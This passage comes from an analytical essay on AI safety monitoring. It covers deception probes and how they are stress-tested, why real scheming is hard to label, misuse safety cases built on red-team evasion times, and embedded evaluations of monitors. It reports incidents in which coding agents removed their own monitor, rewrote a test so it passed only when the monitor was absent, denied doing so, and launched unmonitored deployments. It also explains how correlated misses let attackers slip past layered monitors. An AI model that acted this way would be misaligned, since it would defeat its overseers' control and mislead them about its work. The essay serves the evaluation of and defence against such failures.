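- the probe detects something that merely accompanies deception
- the training examples are too narrow.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for the third explanation in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the false answer follows the formatting instruction. A probe that scores the true answer as more deceptive is probably detecting disobedience. In another test, the false answer is the more likely continuation of the text, and in a third, it matches the private belief of a character the model is playing.

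Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers' own probe, whose training examples included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. Better training data can evidently remove some of these confusions, at least those researchers anticipate.

The deceptive runs in *AgentDecept* came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could detect only what was in the text or in GLM's interpretation of it, so its success is no evidence about what Gemini represented internally, including any intention to deceive.

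### Why nobody can label real scheming

Deception probes are harder to test than misuse probes because the developer needs cases in which the model says something it believes is false, and nobody can observe a belief directly. The developer can test a misuse probe on prompts that experts judge harmful, since a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whatever the model believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why apparent lies are often ambiguous. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make the other players believe something false. A sleeper agent that writes flawed code whenever it reads "2024" may be more like the opossum. A model that lies to its boss in the insider-trading test may be treating the scenario as fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers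 told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to abandon that identity, so its claim to be Qwen may have been honest.

Even labels based on facts can be wrong. One Liars' Bench dataset labels a wrong answer to a question about hazardous science a lie if the model answers correctly in other contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's examples, and it disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

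Researchers can instead train a model to hold a secret belief, but then they have to show that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues did this partly by asking a model to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. As they point out, this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Lies that no existing method can confirm never enter the test set, so the lies in it may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most.

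Nobody has a confirmed set of frontier models that developed a hidden goal on their own and schemed to protect it. The incidents at OpenAI were real misbehaviour, but they don't show whether the models had a lasting plan or only habits that training had rewarded. Developers therefore can't measure a deception probe's recall on natural scheming, though they can measure how often it raises false alarms on ordinary work.

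### Must a deceptive model represent its deception?

Without real examples, the case for deception probes depends partly on theory. To deceive someone deliberately, a model has to keep track of both the truth and what it wants them to believe. "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" suggests that it may be very hard for a model to do this without "thinking" about deception, in which case its activations should contain some sign of it.

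If a model lies in one situation and tells the truth in another, something in its computation must differ between the two. But that difference may not lie along a single direction, the direction may vary with the kind of lie, and a probe trained on staged lies may not find it.

Suppose only two activations matter. In the training data, lies differ from honest replies by [2, 0], so the probe learns the direction w = [1, 0]. In a new setting, lies differ from honest replies by [−0.5, 3]. This difference is larger than the first, and a probe with w = [0, 1] would detect it easily. But the trained probe scores lies 0.5 lower than honest replies, so it ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

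*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied had an AUROC near zero when it answered falsely. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.0. The information was present in both cases, but the narrower training data caused the first probes to misread it.

A shared signal may not exist. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess tactic in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. A chess program may use this tactic often without having an internal feature for it, because each move emerges from a separate search. They doubt that today's language models work exactly this way, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on different mechanisms.

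A probe that works well in one conversation may fail in another with the same model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% when free users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user could therefore miss the goal.

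## Two proposals for arguing from monitoring evidence to safety

Nobody has a set of real schemers to test a probe on or can list every attack a determined user will try. A developer who wants to rely on monitoring must therefore argue from incomplete evidence to a conclusion about risk. A 2025 proposal shows how to do this for misuse and produces a numerical estimate of risk. In November 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outside evaluators, working inside the AI company, check a list of claims about its monitoring for misaligned agents.

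### From red-team hours to a level of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker much. A control case is an argument that the safeguards keep the risk low even if the model is capable.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a control case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's safeguards are refusal training, identity checks, text classifiers on prompts and replies, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and a daily update that blocks new ones. They don't include a probe, but one could be added alongside the classifiers. The attackers are novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

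The developer wants to show that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold T. The argument depends on five supporting claims:

1. The assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route.
2. The developer's tests give a cautious estimate of the risk from that route, looking one month ahead.
3. That estimate is below T.
4. If the risk starts to rise towards T, the developer will fix the problem or restrict access within a month.
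5. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

Red-team tests supply most of the evidence for the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, in any order and any wording, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them instead of actually banning them. It then adds the time a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.

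An "uplift model" converts the extra time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The expected damage per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (In the printed formula for the world without the assistant, p has the wrong subscript, apparently by mistake.)

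Safeguards change p. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests per unit of time, so that r requests take r/Q, and that evading the safeguards for those requests takes an additional time E(r). Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where "pre" stands for the unguarded assistant and "post" for the guarded one. The attacker eventually has the same chance of success, but it takes longer to get there, and some attackers give up first.

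A monitor's recall appears nowhere in these equations. A probe reduces the estimated risk only if it makes attackers spend more time.

### What a probe could add

Suppose that 100 novices attempt an attack each year, that half of those still working give up every four weeks, and that anyone who completes the work has a one-in-ten chance of success. The work takes 40 weeks without an AI assistant. An unguarded assistant shortens it to 12 weeks, during which the attacker needs answers to 60 requests. If the work takes t weeks, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

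100 × 0.1 × 2^(−t/4).

Let the threshold T be 0.05 additional successful attacks per year, or one in 20 years.

The developer first installs a text monitor that misses 10% of disguised requests. An attacker who can make ten tries per working day needs about a day for each answer, or 12 weeks for all 60. The developer then adds a probe that misses 50% of disguised requests, and blocks an exchange if either monitor flags it. If the misses are independent, only 5% of tries get past both monitors, so each answer takes about two days and all 60 take 24 weeks.

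The last three rows of the table change one assumption each.

| Situation | Weeks spent on evasion | Total weeks | Successful attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | – | 40 | 0.010 | – |
| No safeguards | 0 | 12 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Text monitor | 12 | 24 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| Text monitor and probe | 24 | 36 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Both, but attackers are twice as fast as the red team | 12 | 24 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
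| Both, but their misses have a correlation of 0.2 | 15 | 27 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Both, but every attacker has a jailbreak that defeats them | 0 | 12 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

With the text monitor alone, the added risk is almost three times the threshold. Adding the probe lowers it to a fifth of the threshold, even though the probe misses half of all attacks, because every extra four weeks of work halves the number of attackers who finish.

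That halving time is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. If attackers are more patient, with half giving up every eight weeks, the same red-team results imply that the assistant adds 0.13 attacks per year with both monitors in place, well above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that if developers are too cautious, their evaluations will "cry wolf".

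The risk also depends on how the developer connects the monitors. Suppose the probe is a first screen instead, with a threshold low enough that it misses only 5% of disguised requests, and the text monitor reads only what the probe flags. A disguised request now gets past the system 14.5% of the time, since the probe misses 5% and the text monitor misses a tenth of the rest. Evasion takes about 8 weeks, and the added risk is 0.29, twice what it was with no probe. The developer therefore can't argue in a safety case that a probe in this position slows attackers down, but can count the compute it saves as a benefit if that compute goes toward a better second monitor. Anthropic's probe saved enough compute to make it practical to use a classifier that reads whole exchanges.

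### When attackers do better than the red team

Clymer and colleagues say the red team's members should be more competent on average than novice attackers and have at least as much information about the safeguards. They should earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company, since shareholders might want the model released. They may also look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as an attacker would.

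In the example, the conclusion still holds if real attackers are slightly faster than the red team, but it fails once they need about 27% less time to evade the monitors (17.5 weeks instead of 24). Few developers could confidently claim that their red team matches real attackers that closely.

An average evasion time can also obscure the few skilled attackers who account for most of the risk. Suppose one attacker in ten can evade both monitors with no extra effort, while the others still need 24 weeks. The added risk is then 0.13, and that tenth accounts for almost nine-tenths of successful attacks. The full model allows for this by treating evasion time as a distribution, but the distribution comes from the red team, and a small team may not include anyone as good as the best attacker in a hundred.

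Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the system with a probe and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours. The time needed for a successful search could therefore be estimated at about 43 working weeks or at less than one. With only one discovery, there is no good way to decide which estimate is closer to what a real attacker would need.

Sharing jailbreaks is more dangerous than individual skill because one discovery then helps every attacker. If a jailbreak that works on all requests becomes public, the expected number of successful attacks in the example eventually rises from 0.020 to 1.25 per year, the same as without safeguards. The rise takes time because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a leak and found that the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responded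 within one month would act in time.

Their three-month figure depends on the parameters they chose. In the example here, people already partway through an attack would finish at three times their former speed. If the jailbreak works for four weeks, the expected number of successful attacks in that time is about 0.01. If it works for twelve weeks, the number is about 0.2, which is four times what the threshold allows for a whole year. The developer also has to notice the leak, and the monitors won't flag a jailbreak that evades them, so the imaginary developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and even buys them on black markets. A probe could reveal a leaked jailbreak that fools the text monitor, but only if the jailbreak doesn't also fool the probe.

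The remaining row of the table concerns attacks that defeat both monitors together. By the earlier formula for joint misses, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the share of tries that get past both monitors from 5% to 8%, which puts the risk above the threshold. At a correlation of about 0.33, the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses, so it doesn't delay attackers at all. An adaptive attacker will look for wordings that defeat both, so the correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks may be too low.

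Clymer and colleagues' procedure largely avoids this problem. Red-teamers attack all the safeguards except account bans together, so any overlap between the monitors reduces the measured evasion time. A developer who tests the probe separately and multiplies the miss rates does not account for that overlap.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for harms that take only a few requests or follow within days. They also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. They defend this assumption by arguing that a misaligned model would be unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause such harm, and that the models of 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer who is monitoring for misalignment rather than misuse can't take the assumption for granted.

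### Apollo's claims about internal monitoring

In an "embedded evaluation", independent evaluators work inside an AI company and test its claims about safety. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply Apollo Research's version of this idea to the monitors that watch a company's own agents. They note that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. They propose six claims for evaluators to test, beginning with coverage, capability and trust:

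- Coverage: monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.
- Capability: if a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it.
- Trust: the company can trust the monitors.

A rogue internal deployment is, roughly, a model running inside the company that developed it but outside that company's control. monika_j and Hobbhahn focus on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. They leave out sandboxes and other means of containing the damage.

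This proposal has no equivalent of the hours an attacker spends in the misuse case. The misuse safety case depends on many novices giving up after they fail, but an agent may need only one unmonitored opportunity, and no survey of experts could estimate how long it would keep trying.

A probe's test results can't support the coverage claim because they show how the probe performs on the cases it reads, not which cases it reads. To check coverage, an evaluator needs a list of everything the company runs and a way to find what the list leaves out. Probes make the claim easier to satisfy because they take so little compute that a company has less reason to exempt any work. But someone has to train a probe for each model and connect it to the software that runs that model, and a probe on one model doesn't monitor a second model that the agent starts.

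Test results can partly support the capability claim. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a particular model if it were misaligned. An evaluator can plant misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test catches it, or check whether the actual model can fool the test. Redwood argues that current evidence of either kind is weak. For a probe, the first approach would measure recall on planted behaviour, such as the hidden side tasks that Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their agents. The second would test whether the model can change its activations enough to avoid an alarm. Passing both tests would show that the probe detects these planted behaviours and that the model couldn't evade it in these trials, but the model's activations during a rogue deployment could still be different.

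The clearest advantage of probes is that they are easier to trust than language model monitors. A language model that monitors a copy of itself might share the copy's goals and blind spots. A linear probe is a list of weights and a constant, so it has no goals and can't choose to let something pass. However, its input comes from the monitored model, so an evaluator still has to ask whether that model's activations will continue to mean what they meant in training.

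A probe's properties don't determine what a company will do after an alarm, including what it discloses. In June, OpenAI staff received an alert about an evaluation and let it continue, which shows that a company's response can be the weakest part of the process.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published seven weeks before the post on monitoring, set out four claims a developer should be able to make confidently about the models themselves: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests find no tendency to do so, the model never attempted subversion during internal use, and the developer would detect subversive reasoning.

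The third of these claims depends heavily on monitoring. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion. If the monitors had a 90% chance of catching such an attempt and found nothing, the probability falls to 1.1%. If they had a 50% chance, it falls only to 5.3%. If they can't recognise this kind of subversion at all, it stays at 10%, however many months have passed without an alarm. How much a clean record should reassure the reviewer therefore depends on the monitors' recall on real subversion, which nobody knows.

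### OpenAI's plan for each category of workload

OpenAI plans to demand a separate safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload, and its systems will shut down any workload that doesn't comply, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The plan followed two incidents in which agents weakened their own monitoring. In one, described earlier, an agent silenced security alerts because a user had told it not to post in Slack.

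In the other, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a software system from an existing example without changing the user's tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it hadn't.

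OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, and no safeguard stopped either run automatically. The company has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment without monitoring. Even a probe with perfect recall would have flagged nothing in those deployments, because it would not have been running there. OpenAI has since updated the model that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring.

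It makes sense to write a separate case for each category because different kinds of work go through different layers. Frontier training runs go straight to the reviewing model, so the probes have no role in that case. For work that the probes do screen, OpenAI would need to show how much the probes miss, and the random 5% audit could provide part of that evidence.

Automatic termination would help enforce such a case, since a team that neglected its monitoring would lose its workload. But software can enforce only conditions it can check. It can confirm that a monitor is running, is the approved version and was tested recently, but not that it would recognise a new form of sabotage. If the enforceable conditions become the whole standard, a workload could meet them all with a monitor that misses most misbehaviour.

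OpenAI also plans to probe the activations of the models in these incidents to find out whether they failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. Probe errors would do less harm in investigating these known incidents than in an alarm system.

### Who checks the claims

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so outside checks matter. But the public may see little of what outside evaluators find. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, and that the company then received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

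In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second, broader test of the monitors, but not yet on its scope.

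Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This particularly limits checks on coverage, because staff may discuss an unmonitored experiment there without ever recording it in the official documentation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

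*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. For monitoring, a good practical reason to prefer this to a four-month pilot is that an evaluator who certifies coverage in January can't know what kinds of work the company will start in June.

### How much credit a probe deserves

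The best reason to give probes weight is that they can score all the traffic. Suppose a company can afford to have a language model review 5% of its traffic, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the misbehaviour it reads. If it reads a random 5%, it catches 4.5% of all misbehaviour. If a probe picks the 5% instead, and recognises only 30% of unfamiliar misbehaviour, the total would rise to 27%, six times as much for nearly the same cost.

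Probes also use a signal other than text, and that signal becomes more valuable as models gain control over what their written reasoning reveals. In Anthropic's experiments, a probe and a text classifier together detected more than either alone.

The strongest objection is that the 30% in this example is invented, and a developer would have to invent it too, because all published recall figures for probes come from behaviour that somebody staged or had already found. Text monitors have the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor, which read agents' reasoning and tool use, performed perfectly in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much such monitoring misses in open-ended real traffic. The problem is worse for probes, which can't follow a general rule as a language model can.

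Probes have also not been proven to fail independently of other monitors, since no developer has published joint miss rates for a deployed probe and the layers behind it.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. A company deciding whether to run a probe only needs to know that it is better than the alternative. If the alternative is to read almost nothing, a probe with unknown recall is still well worth the small amount of compute it uses. A safety case has to show that the remaining risk is low, and in the example 73% of the misbehaviour still gets through. For unfamiliar misbehaviour, a reviewer should therefore assume that the probe catches nothing, check whether the safety case still holds, and treat anything the probe does catch as extra protection. For known kinds of misuse, the reviewer can give the probe more credit, because developers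 can test it on realistic attacks and pay people to invent new ones.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer needs the recall at the threshold the company uses and the false-positive rate on real traffic at that threshold, neither of which an AUROC provides. The developer should fix the threshold before the test and report results for each kind of harm separately, with the number of cases. If a probe catches 95 of 100 staged attacks, its true recall on attacks of that kind could be from about 89% to 98%. Asking for the code is also worthwhile, because an error in setting a threshold raised one deception probe's apparent recall from 73% to 96%.

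To measure joint misses, the developer should run all the layers on the same harmful cases, including those an earlier layer would normally have cleared, and count how many cases each layer missed and how many they all missed. The cases should include successful attacks on each layer, to show the reviewer how often attacks built to defeat the text monitor also defeat the probe.

Adaptive tests should target the whole system, and the report should state who attacked it, what they knew, how much they could earn and how long they tried. A finding of no successful attacks means little without the number of hours spent attacking. By the 3/n rule used earlier, 1,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one success every 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. Tests for misalignment should include AI agents as attackers. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies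 strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI's tests include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable its monitors.

OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of compute to search for misbehaviour. The agents change a task, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI plans to make this a core source of evidence for its safety cases, and it can also check whether its safeguards would detect the failures that the agents provoke. These failures are more varied than the cases in a fixed test set, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

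Audits of unflagged traffic show what the system misses in real use if the auditor can recognise those misses. A reviewer should therefore ask the company to plant known cases in the audited sample. If the auditor finds 18 of 20, its recall on such cases is probably between 70% and 97%, and the company can use that range to adjust its estimate of the probe's misses.

The same planted cases can measure how long detection takes. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes systems in which a monitor flags suspicious transcripts and people then decide how to respond. The delay that matters is the time from the agent's action to that decision. A company that reports only how quickly its software raises an alert leaves out the time people take to decide, which is the slower part.

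Showing that the probe covers all of the activity it is meant to monitor requires separate evidence. The servers that run a model can count the tokens it produces and the tokens the probe scores, and the two totals should match. A reviewer can also compare the list of monitored workloads with a separate record of compute use, such as billing, to find models missing from the list.

This evidence applies to particular versions of the model, the probe and the other layers. Duan found that fine-tuning substantially weakened about half of the probes tested, so a developer should repeat the recall and joint-miss tests after each update, before relying on the probe again. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A safety case should therefore specify the versions it covers and what the developer will do if a retest fails, such as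 sending all traffic to the reviewing model until the probe is repaired.
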